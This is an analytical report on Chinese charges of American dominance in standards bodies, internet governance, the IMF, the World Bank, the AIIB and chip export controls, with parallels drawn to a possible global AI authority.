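WAPI was incompatible with the IEEE's system and used an encryption algorithm that the Chinese government kept secret, so foreign companies could not write their own version. *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* (Mark, 2004) reported that Beijing limited the code to about half a dozen young Chinese companies, so all others would have needed a Chinese partner. American industry asked the Bush administration to take a tougher line, and China suspended the WAPI requirement after US officials met Vice-Premier Wu Yi in April 2004. Washington had used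 its trade power to protect its companies, and no neutral body ruled on the dispute. But the requirement would have been hard to defend under the trade rules that China had accepted little more than two years earlier.

China then submitted WAPI to ISO on the "fast track", which skips most of the drafting before a vote. ISO approval would have made a new mandate much safer. ISO moved WAPI to a slower track but kept 802.11i on the fast one. EE Times reported that at a meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, in early 2005, the Chinese delegation accused ISO of favouring the IEEE and walked out.

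China submitted a revised version that October, and ISO's members voted on the two proposals in parallel, with the option of approving both. When the ballots closed in March 2006, 86 per cent had supported 802.11i and 22 per cent WAPI. In comments submitted with their votes, some members objected that China had developed WAPI in private, that it did not work with existing Wi-Fi and that parts of it remained secret. The last objection was partly out of date, since China had declassified the algorithm in January, according to the Linux Wireless wiki. New Zealand's standards body thought some of WAPI's mechanisms might be valuable additions to later standards.

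A Chinese industry group blamed a "conspiracy" led by Intel and the IEEE and asked ISO to investigate, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. The complaint had some basis, since the IEEE's working group had circulated detailed arguments against WAPI during the ballot and several members remarked on the intense lobbying. ISO arranged a meeting in the Czech Republic in June to hear China's appeal, but the Chinese delegation walked out of that too, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

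Lobbying may have changed some votes in 2006, but WAPI would have needed more than three times the support it received to pass. China resubmitted it in October 2009, and in January 2010 a majority voted in favour, with the American and British bodies the main opponents. Engineers could read the algorithm by then, so its secrecy had probably cost China votes in 2006. ISO never published WAPI as a standard. From 2009, China also used its market power to promote WAPI, approving new phones with Wi-Fi only if they supported it.

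### Who controls internet names

American control over the internet's naming system was more direct. A central file, the root zone, lists the top-level domains, such as .com and .cn, and the servers that hold the records for each. From 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, managed the file under contract to the US Commerce Department, which had to authorise every change. No other government had this power. Washington never used it to remove a country's domain, but in August 2005 it asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx domain for pornography, and ICANN's board rejected the plan the following year.

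China wanted governments to decide internet policy together under the UN, preferably through the ITU, and pressed for this at the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Sha Zukang, who had negotiated the nuclear test ban treaty for China, was by then its ambassador in Geneva and spoke for it in the preparatory talks. Brazil and Iran also objected to the American role, and shortly before the Tunis meeting the European Union proposed that governments share in oversight collectively. The United States refused, and the summit left ICANN as it was and created an Internet Governance Forum that could discuss policy but not decide it.

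Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, writes that the United States brokered the internet governance arrangements to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. In his account, Beijing had to accept them abroad while it built its own censorship system at home. China chose to stay away from ICANN's advisory committee of governments for most of the 2000s because Taiwan had a seat there.

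At an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed treaty language that would have given all governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers. They withdrew it after strong opposition. The conference still split, with 89 states signing a revised telecommunications treaty and 55, including the United States, declining.

Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 made Washington's special role in overseeing ICANN harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up the role, on condition that no government-led or intergovernmental body took it over. Its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Governments continue to advise ICANN alongside companies, engineers and user groups, and the organisation is still subject to American courts and sanctions law.

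China's 2017 strategy for cyberspace still called for ICANN to become a truly independent international institution. China had always objected both to a single government holding power over everyone else's domains and to private companies and engineers making decisions that Beijing thought belonged to states. The handover removed the US government's power, but the Commerce Department had conceded nothing on the role of companies and engineers. An AI authority independent of Washington could face the same objection to private decision-making if it gave developers a formal vote.

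### "New IP"

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed that the ITU design a successor to the internet's basic protocols, which they called "New IP". Sharp (2020) summarises their case in *An Analysis of the "New IP" Proposal to the ITU-T*, a discussion paper for the Internet Society. They argued that the existing network suited telephones and computers better than factory machines and satellites, risked splitting into separate networks, and was not secure enough. The new one, they said, would have variable-length addresses, deliver data within guaranteed times and build security into its design.

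The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that maintains the existing protocols, answered in March 2020 with its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*. The IETF pointed out that billions of simple connected devices already used the internet and that its members had worked on satellite links since the 1990s. It also found that the plan contradicted itself, because the sponsors wanted to avoid complicated translation between networks, but separate address systems would require it. Nobody had brought the idea to the IETF, which holds the copyright on the protocols and controls changes to them.

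Sharp adds that most barriers between networks are commercial or political, so a new protocol would not remove them. The internet already consists of more than 60,000 independent networks, each making its own technical choices. Many of the security features the sponsors wanted already exist, but operators have not always thought them worth the expense.

Other critics worried more about who would control the network. The RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, objected in its *Response to "New IP, Shaping Future Network" proposal* (2020) that the plan would move away from bottom-up decisions. Hogewoning, who worked on internet governance there, wrote that Huawei staff had openly presented New IP as a chance to make governance top-down. Under the plan, central authorities could also order parts of the network to block a particular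 flow of data.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, insisted that New IP was "purely technical" and asked people not to politicise it, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei rotating chairman* (2020). He said he had chosen the name himself, by analogy with 5G's "New Radio", and that experts from Italy, Britain, Canada and elsewhere were free to join the research. The engineers' motives may well have been purely technical, but the objection to central control would hold whatever they intended, and one of New IP's sponsors was a government ministry.

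The plan failed at the ITU, the body that China preferred, while a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, was its secretary-general. A study group met online on 18 December 2020 with 116 delegates from 34 countries. According to ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting* (2020), it could not agree to create the new lines of work, consult member states about them or even continue discussing them. RIPE NCC's *Status update ITU discussions* (2021) lists the objectors, including all 27 EU members, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, and reports little support beyond the original sponsors. Much of the formal opposition was European. A joint paper recorded in ITU's *New IP, Future Vertical Communication Networks or similar proposals* (2020) came from 22 European governments, the EU, the RIPE NCC and two telecoms industry associations, but not the United States.

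### Huawei and the IEEE

The IEEE gave China a stronger example of American power over an organisation that regards itself as international. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Six days later the IEEE issued guidance barring Huawei employees from editing or reviewing papers for its journals. They could still attend its standards meetings and submit proposals, according to Asian Scientist's *IEEE Bans Huawei-Affiliated Academics From Its Peer Review Process*.

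A professor at Peking University with no ties to Huawei resigned from an IEEE editorial board in protest. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society, which it accused of betraying the basic principles of a research group (Zhao, 2019, *China's Leading Computer Science Research Group Tells Members to Stay Away*). On 2 June the IEEE lifted the restriction. Its president explained that it had acted quickly to protect volunteers from prosecution and had then asked the US government how far the rules applied (Moura, 2019, *A message from the IEEE President*).

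The revised guidance, IEEE (2019), shows that the IEEE, as a New York corporation, considered itself bound by American export rules in all its activities worldwide. Even an email or a conversation could count as an export. The IEEE could lift its ban on Huawei's staff because the rules exempt information open to the interested public, such as published papers and the proceedings of open conferences. This exemption would protect an AI agency under American jurisdiction less, because much of what its inspectors learned would be confidential.

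The restrictions also hurt American companies. Some kept quiet in standards meetings that Huawei attended because they feared that a technical discussion might break the law. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could share certain technology for standards work without a licence.

### Who holds the posts

In Chinese, the influence at stake in these disputes is called institutional discourse power (*zhiduxing huayuquan*), meaning a state's ability to set agendas, rules and standards inside international institutions. *Quan* can mean either a right or a power, so the phrase covers both the right to be heard and the power to get one's way. Chinese writers on standards often say more bluntly that whoever sets the standard has the say. In October 2015, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the aim of increasing China's institutional discourse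 power in global economic governance.

*2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* ("Notable results in internationalising China's standards in 2025"; Li, 2026), an article in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, reports the figures officials use to measure progress. According to the market regulator, China sent ISO and the IEC 505 proposals in 2025, about 16 per cent more than the year before, and led the drafting of 285 standards that they published. The regulator presents the work as a way to strengthen industry and contribute to development worldwide, and Li does not use the term "discourse power".

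Secretariats are another common measure. The country that holds one leads a committee's administration and has some influence over its agenda. The 2021 figures below come from *Participation in ISO*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, and the 2025 figures come from Clingendael.

| Country | ISO secretariats, November 2021 | ISO secretariats, March 2025 | IEC secretariats, November 2021 |
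|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 132 | 134 | 36 |
| United States | 98 | 92 | 27 |
| China | 68 | 90 | 11 |
| Japan | 81 | 84 | 23 |
| France | 79 | 82 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 77 | 76 | 19 |

These figures do not support a charge of American hegemony over ISO as a whole. Germany, France and Britain together held 292 secretariats in March 2025, more than three times the American total, and China had nearly caught up with the United States. A July 2026 list from the Japanese Standards Association shows seven Europeans, one American and one Chinese member on the 15-member board that oversees ISO's technical work.

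The complaint that rich countries dominate is much better supported. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) counts the leaders of working groups as well as secretariats. By that count, China's leadership posts at ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, but members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent of all posts, and countries outside both China and the OECD held 4.5 per cent. China's rise has therefore done little for the developing countries on whose behalf it often speaks.

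The United States Studies Centre found that China had fewer ISO and IEC posts than expected from its patents and scientific papers, while European countries had more. The United States also had fewer than expected from its patents. Chinese subsidies may inflate the patent and paper counts, but the shortfall in posts makes it harder to argue that China has already taken over the two organisations. Japan is also pursuing posts. A draft plan in its Cabinet Secretariat's *知的財産推進計画２０２６・国際標準部分抜粋（案）* (2026) sets a target of remaining among the top five holders of ISO and IEC secretariats in 2030.

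Chinese companies supplied 4 per cent of contributions to the ITU's telecommunications standards in 2002 and 55 per cent in 2021. In a study that Congress ordered, American participants complained that many Chinese proposals were poor and slowed the committees down. Clingendael links the volume to government rewards for companies that lead standards work. Despite this volume, China did not win agreement on New IP, an important proposal.

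American influence is stronger in digital technology. In 2021, SESEC identified 100 ISO committees related to digital technology, of which the United States ran 24, Germany 16, Japan 14 and China seven. China took part in all 22 subcommittees of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, but ran none. ANSI manages JTC 1 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) and has nominated its next chair, who will serve from 2027 to 2029 (Japanese Standards Association, *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026*, 2026). China is gaining ground there too. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that China promoted a new group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, at a JTC 1 meeting it hosted in Chengdu in November 2025.

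JTC 1's subcommittee on AI, SC 42, produces voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Beijing also gives WAICO, its Shanghai organisation, a role in AI standards. SC 42 held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018. ANSI ran its secretariat, but the first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at Huawei. Chinese companies have often hired experienced Western engineers to represent them in such bodies, and an American company with offices in five countries can have employees in five national delegations. Counting posts by country can therefore miss Chinese influence in a post listed as American, or American influence in one listed as German or British.

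## Votes at the IMF and World Bank, and the banks China founded, from 2008

Votes at the IMF and the World Bank depend mainly on how much money a member has put in, whereas most standards bodies give each country or each engineer one vote. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and reviews its members' economic policies, while the World Bank lends for development. The United States led the creation of both at the end of the Second World War.

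China's complaint is strongest when it is about changing the rules. The United States has enough votes to block any change in how the IMF shares out votes, including one that would end this power. China's share of world output rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but it still has only about 6 per cent of IMF votes. That gap is the largest of any member.

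### Quotas, basic votes and the American veto

Each IMF member pays in a sum called its quota, which also affects how much it can borrow. It receives one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota. The SDR is the IMF's reserve asset and unit of account, valued against a basket of dollars, euros, renminbi, yen and pounds. Every member also has the same number of basic votes, which give small states a little more weight than their money would. Basic votes fell from about 11 per cent of the total when the IMF began to about 2 per cent by 2008, because quotas grew while each member's basic votes stayed the same. An amendment proposed that year increased basic votes and fixed their share of the total, which is now about 5.5 per cent.

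A formula from 2008 guides the size of quotas:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the member's share of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. As Forethought explains, GDP here is a blend of 60 per cent output at market exchange rates and 40 per cent output adjusted for local prices. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from other countries, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small members. Counting openness helps European countries that trade heavily with their neighbours. Governments negotiate the actual quotas, so the formula is only a guide. On recent data, the formula would give China roughly twice its present quota share.

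A member can block a proposal alone if all the other members together hold too few votes to pass it. Changing IMF quotas requires 85 per cent of all votes, so any member or group with more than 15 per cent can block a change. According to IMF figures from 2024, the United States had 16.50 per cent of the votes, Japan 6.14 per cent and China 6.08 per cent.

Groups of countries can also block a decision. European Union members hold about a quarter of the votes. The original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) hold about 14 per cent, slightly too little to block a decision, but the countries that joined in 2024 and 2025 bring the group above 15 per cent. China can therefore help to block a reform it dislikes, but it cannot pass one that the United States opposes.

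At the World Bank's main lending arm, the United States had 16.05 per cent of the votes in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page. Amending the charter there also takes 85 per cent. Members raised the threshold from 80 per cent in 1989, when the American share was slipping below 20 per cent. The Congressional Research Service notes that Washington has let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its costs, while protecting its veto. This history supports the Chinese complaint better than the present percentages do, because members changed a rule so that one of them could keep its veto.

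The US veto does not cover ordinary loans, which need only a simple majority. The United States also does not have more votes than its economy would justify, since it produces about a quarter of world output. China's vote at the IMF is more than 11 percentage points below its share of world output, but the United States could give up only 1.5 points before losing its veto. Most of the votes needed to close China's gap would therefore have to come from other countries, and many of those that could give up votes are in Europe.

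Weaker states have often accepted unequal votes in return for a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, report that 77 per cent of founding treaties with weighted voting contain an exit clause, compared with 41 per cent of those that require unanimity. They quote an adviser to the US State Department who expected the right of withdrawal to restrain the large members of the IMF. The right to leave offers little protection to a government that urgently needs a loan. China has $3.5 trillion in foreign reserves and could manage without the IMF, but it has stayed and asked for more votes.

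### Zhou Xiaochuan's essay

On 23 March 2009, during the global financial crisis and ten days before leaders of the G20 large economies met in London, the governor of China's central bank published a proposal titled *Reform the International Monetary System* (Zhou, 2009). He argued that it was risky for the world to keep its reserves in one country's currency, because that country's central bank has to look after its own economy while the rest of the world also depends on its decisions. If it fights inflation at home, other countries may run short of money for trade, and if it stimulates its economy too much, it may flood world markets with its currency. The economist Robert Triffin had described a version of this dilemma around 1960.

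Zhou never named the dollar, as FinanceAsia pointed out that week. He was building on an idea that a group including China, India and Russia had put forward earlier in the month. He wanted a reserve currency with a stable value and clear rules for issuing it. Its managers could adjust the supply, but not to suit any single country's interests. John Maynard Keynes had proposed a similar unit in the 1940s, the bancor, with a value based on thirty commodities.

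Zhou expected such a currency to take a long time, so he suggested starting with the SDR, which governments could use only among themselves and with international institutions. Under his plan, the IMF would issue more SDRs, and members would approve a 1997 amendment so that countries that had joined since 1981 received their share. Companies could use SDRs for trade, investment and bookkeeping. The SDR's basket would include the currencies of all major economies, and the IMF would manage part of its members' reserves in a common fund.

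The essay is milder than most Chinese writing on hegemony. Zhou blamed the design of the system and accepted that the country issuing the reserve currency might not intend to cause crises. His plan would have given the IMF more power even though the United States had a veto there, so he was objecting to dependence on one country's currency, not to strong international institutions. China also stood to lose heavily if the dollar fell, since it held about $2 trillion in reserves, mostly in dollars.

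Governments carried out the easier parts. In August 2009, the IMF issued SDRs worth about $250 billion and the 1997 amendment took effect. The renminbi joined the basket in 2016. But the SDR never became a currency that companies use, and the dollar is still the main reserve currency. A larger role for the SDR would have left votes unequal, because the IMF distributes new SDRs in proportion to quotas.

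### Reform and the US Congress

Members had begun to adjust the quotas before Zhou wrote. In 2006 they raised those of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which IMF (2008) describes as the most underrepresented members. In 2010 they agreed on a much larger change, which would double total quotas from about 238.5 billion to 477 billion SDRs, according to the IMF, and move more than six percentage points of quota share to underrepresented countries. China's vote would rise from just under 4 per cent to just over 6 per cent, making it the third largest.

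President Obama's administration had helped to negotiate the agreement and supported it. But the quota increases depended on an amendment to the IMF's charter. Members with 85 per cent of the votes had to accept the amendment, and the administration could not do so without Congress. Members had hoped to finish by late 2012, but Congress did not approve the package until December 2015, as part of a spending bill. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016.

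Many of the objections in Congress had little to do with China. Some Republicans worried about the cost and about the IMF's large loans to Greece, and Congress made its approval conditional on tighter rules for such lending. Even so, one country's domestic politics had delayed for five years an agreement among nearly all the others. The Senate had already rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 after another president had signed it. Beijing therefore has reason to doubt that Congress will approve what an American president promises about sharing power in an institution.

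Later reviews changed less. The IMF ended one in 2020 without increasing quotas. In the next, the sixteenth, members agreed in December 2023 to raise every quota by 50 per cent. This left voting shares unchanged, so the United States would keep its veto, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. The increase had not taken effect by April 2026, according to The National (2026). The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) explains that the seventeenth review, which could redistribute votes, cannot finish until Congress approves the sixteenth. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told ministers that he was working to get that approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026).

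Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, called the seventeenth review the first opportunity since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. They expected countries to see the result as illegitimate if it left the formula and the shares unchanged, and said one obstacle was American and Japanese reluctance to strengthen China. In April 2026 ministers approved the Diriyah principles, named after a Saudi town, to guide the negotiations. According to the IMF text, members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works but have agreed to develop a new one. The G-24, a group of developing countries, welcomed the principles in its *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026) and asked for "timely and meaningful progress".

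Bessent also wants a new formula, and said that any redistribution should reflect members' relative position in the world economy. That appears to favour China, but much depends on what the formula counts, since more weight for GDP would help China and more for openness would help Europe. In the same statement, he urged the IMF to look more closely at "non-market policies", a phrase American officials often use about China.

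Reform of the World Bank has stalled for similar reasons. Vestergaard and Wade, who interviewed Bank staff and board members, found that the United States resisted a meaningful increase in China's votes, Japan was determined not to let China overtake it, and European countries wanted to keep their individual seats on the board. Shareholders may also buy enough new shares in a capital increase to keep their percentage, so any of them can refuse to let its vote shrink. The latest review of shareholdings ended in April 2026 without a redistribution, and the next is planned for 2030. The State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026) blames "some countries" for obstructing these reforms to maintain their hegemony. Several countries did resist the reforms, but their motives differed.

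An unwritten agreement also gives the top job at the IMF to a European and the presidency of the World Bank to an American. The Diriyah principles call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent" choice of the IMF's managing director. ThisDay's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (2026) presents this as a significant departure, but the IMF's board promised much the same in 2011 and then chose Christine Lagarde of France over the governor of Mexico's central bank. China supported Lagarde. That year the IMF created an additional post of deputy managing director, which by custom has gone to a Chinese citizen ever since. The practice of reserving posts by nationality has therefore helped China as well as hurt it.

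### Loan conditions and influence over staff

The IMF and the World Bank often lend on condition that a government changes its policies. Chinese leaders have presented their own aid as an alternative since 1964, when Premier Zhou Enlai listed eight principles for it, including that it would come with no conditions. Xi Jinping repeated the promise to African leaders in 2018, saying that Chinese aid would have "no political strings". Chinese critics of the IMF often cite the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when the IMF required Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand to keep interest rates high, restructure their banks and open their economies further to foreign business.

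Justin Yifu Lin, a Chinese economist, was the World Bank's chief economist from 2008 to 2012. In *Going Beyond Aid* (2017), he and Yan Wang argue that Western lenders concentrated on privatisation and free markets and neglected the particular obstacles that held a country back, such as a shortage of electricity or roads. They think China has been more useful because it combines loans with trade and investment, and builds the infrastructure. Their argument is about development rather than hegemony, since economists with no interest in American power could have given the same bad advice.

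China's state lenders also impose demanding terms. The Congressional Research Service cites research showing that their contracts have included confidentiality clauses and foreign bank accounts that the lender controls as security. Chinese creditors have also blocked some attempts to reduce poor countries' debts. The contract terms protect repayment and do not require policy changes such as privatising railways, so the promise of no political strings may be true in a narrow sense, though a government that has secretly pledged some of its revenue has still lost some freedom.

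China has found it useful to borrow from the existing banks. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank lent more than $17 billion to the Chinese government and Chinese companies between 2020 and 2025, and Chinese officials have described the loans as a way to adopt project standards and gain expertise. Chinese companies also win about a fifth, by value, of the construction contracts that the development banks finance. They win 40 per cent at the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States have the most votes. World Bank lending to China is now ending, and Bessent called the planned phase-out "long overdue".

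Clark and Dolan's *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), one of the studies the Congressional Research Service cites on American influence, examines how that influence works at the World Bank. Clark and Dolan compared the conditions on the Bank's loans with the borrowers' votes at the United Nations and found that governments that voted with the United States had to make fewer reforms, in fewer and less sensitive areas. They did not find evidence that borrowers traded their votes for active American help, and propose instead that the Bank's staff, consciously or not, design programmes that Washington will like.

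This supports the complaint that American interests affect lending, but not the idea that Washington dictates the terms of each loan. The evidence is also only a correlation, and governments that vote with the United States may already have policies the Bank approves of. If the explanation is right, redistributing votes would not be enough to end the bias, because staff would also have to change their expectations about which proposals succeed. Similarly, the IMF's independent evaluators found that the quality of its advice differs between rich and developing countries, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026).

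China, with far fewer votes, has also influenced the World Bank informally. According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials pressed the Bank's Taiwanese employees to obtain Chinese passports and blocked a report that recommended reform of China's state-owned companies. They also pressed for a better rating in *Doing Business*, the Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy it was to run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the ranking for the Bank, found that staff had changed data for the 2018 edition, moving China from 85th place to 78th, when the Bank's leaders wanted Chinese support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, denied wrongdoing and remained head of the IMF, which she had led since 2019. The Bank stopped publishing the ranking.

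### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016, partly because it was dissatisfied with its votes at the IMF and World Bank. The Obama administration had discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, Germany, France and Australia joined anyway. The bank lends mainly for infrastructure such as power lines and railways. As at the World Bank, votes depend mostly on shareholdings, with a smaller portion divided equally among members.

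The AIIB's most important decisions, such as amending the charter, increasing the capital or electing the president, need the support of two-thirds of the members and three-quarters of the votes. Any member with more than 25 per cent of the votes can therefore block them. China has 26.4 per cent, which puts it above the threshold by almost the same margin as the United States at the IMF. When the founders signed the charter in 2015, Chinese officials said that they were not seeking a veto and that new members might dilute China's share. The bank has since grown from 57 founding members to about 110, but China still has its veto.

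The New Development Bank in the last row of the table is the one that China founded with the other original BRICS countries.

| Institution | US votes | China's votes | Votes needed for the most important decisions | Who can block them alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | 16.5% | 6.1% | 85% | United States |
| World Bank (main lending arm) | 16.05% | About 6% | 85% | United States |
| AIIB | Not a member | 26.4% | 75% | China |
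| New Development Bank | Not a member | Under 20% | Two-thirds, including four of the five founders | Nobody |

Beijing can defend its position at the AIIB by pointing out that China subscribed about 30 per cent of the capital and cannot block an ordinary loan alone, because loans need only a simple majority. An American official could defend the US veto at the World Bank in much the same way. China can still consistently argue that votes should follow the size of economies and change as they grow, but that is a different principle from the equality of states. Votes based on output would help China and India but do little for most of Africa, just as votes based on compute in an AI authority would do little for countries without data centres.

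The AIIB has behaved much like the older banks, which is the best reply to suspicions about it. Its first president, Jin Liqun, had been a vice-president of the Asian Development Bank, and Natalie Lichtenstein, an American who had spent her career as a World Bank lawyer, led the drafting of its charter. It financed three of its first four projects jointly with established lenders. India has been its largest borrower. In June 2020, two days after Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in a border clash, the AIIB approved a $750 million loan to India for its Covid-19 response. In March 2022 it suspended its business in Russia and Belarus because of the invasion of Ukraine, although Beijing opposed Western sanctions and Russia was one of the bank's largest shareholders.

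These cases are good evidence because China's political interests seemed to favour the opposite outcome. They do not prove that Beijing lacks control, since it may value the bank's reputation more than its compliance. The AIIB raises money by selling bonds to international investors and needs a high credit rating to borrow cheaply. Open political interference, or lending to a country under heavy sanctions, would put that rating at risk and embarrass the European members, whose presence helps give the bank its standing.

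Other evidence suggests closer ties to the Chinese state. Both of the AIIB's presidents are former Chinese vice-ministers of finance. The State Council's white paper lists the bank and a Chinese state investment fund among the achievements of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad. A multilateral bank with about 110 members would not normally be listed as part of one member's foreign policy, though governments often claim credit for organisations they helped to found.

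The most serious accusation against the AIIB came from its head of communications, a Canadian named Bob Pickard, who resigned in June 2023, left China and said that the Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada immediately halted its government's dealings with the bank and began a review, but Britain, Germany and France did not follow it at the time. The AIIB called the accusation baseless, and within weeks it published an internal review that found no evidence for it. Pickard had seen the management at first hand, but his public account was mainly about Party members' power within the offices, not about particular loans that the Party had changed. The bank's denial also has a weakness, since its own staff carried out the internal review. By June 2026 Canada had suspended its participation indefinitely.

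### The New Development Bank

China accepted more equal terms at the New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded in 2015. Each founder subscribed $10 billion and received a fifth of the votes, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. The bank's most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the support of four of the five founders, so no country has a veto. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, but its first president was Indian and the next two were Brazilian. By March 2026 it had approved $42.9 billion for 139 projects, according to the State Council's white paper.

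The equality applies only to the founders. Together they must hold at least 55 per cent of the votes, however many countries join, and no later member can have more than 7 per cent. A newcomer such as Bangladesh or Egypt could therefore complain of a closed group at the top, as China does about the IMF. Still, the bank shows that Beijing will give up a dominant vote when partners it wants insist on equality, at least where the sums are modest and the headquarters are in China.

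The same five countries also created a $100 billion fund, the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, to help one another in a currency crisis. China promised $41 billion of it and has the largest vote. Under the founding treaty, a member can draw only 30 per cent of its allowance with just the group's approval. To receive the rest, it must also have an IMF programme, with the IMF's usual conditions. China and its partners therefore left it to the IMF, which they had criticised, to judge whether the policies of a country borrowing their money were sound.

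## Chip controls and the charge of technological hegemony, from 2018

The United States uses its own law to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so no international body votes on the rules. The rules also bind companies in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere, because almost nobody can make an advanced chip without American software or machinery. Chinese officials call this technological hegemony. The dispute matters for a global AI authority because the authority would have to count and inspect the same chips.

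### How American rules reach foreign companies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and exporters need a licence to send them to certain countries. The rules also cover foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American parts.

BIS can go further against particular organisations. In April 2018 it barred American suppliers from dealing with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month and resumed them after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board. BIS similarly restricts organisations on its Entity List, to which it added Huawei in 2019. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation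 anything that American rules cover, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

Even after the listing, Huawei could have its own chips made in Taiwan by TSMC, because they contained little American content. BIS closed this gap in 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a product made abroad if a manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it. For example, if Huawei's engineers design a chip in Shenzhen and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on American etching machines, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States and no American company owns it. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. A foreign company that ignored the rule would risk a fine or a place on the Entity List, which could cut it off from the machines and software it depends on.

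The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They required licences for chips above set computing and connection speeds, for many machines that make advanced chips, and for chips going to Chinese supercomputers. BIS again used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips from other countries. American citizens also needed permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some engineers left their jobs in China within days.

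Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections between its chips until they fell below the limit. BIS dropped the connection-speed test a year later. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a worldwide licence requirement, introduced at the same time, based on where the buyer has its headquarters. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by taking delivery in Singapore. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20.

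Washington also needed help from two allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies lead in several other kinds of equipment. The Netherlands had kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) reported that the United States was urging both governments to adopt similar measures. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some older lithography machines in September. Neither country's rules named China.

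The three governments acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked new controls. They also had unequal power. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. An ally could therefore write its own rules only if Washington found them strict enough.

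### From the diffusion rule to rented chips

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely. About 120 other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, faced national limits, for most of them roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. China and other states under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

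In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It complained that the rule reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status", a complaint close to Beijing's own. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*, BIS promised to rescind and replace the rule and not to enforce it in the meantime. A year later, exporters were still relying on that promise.

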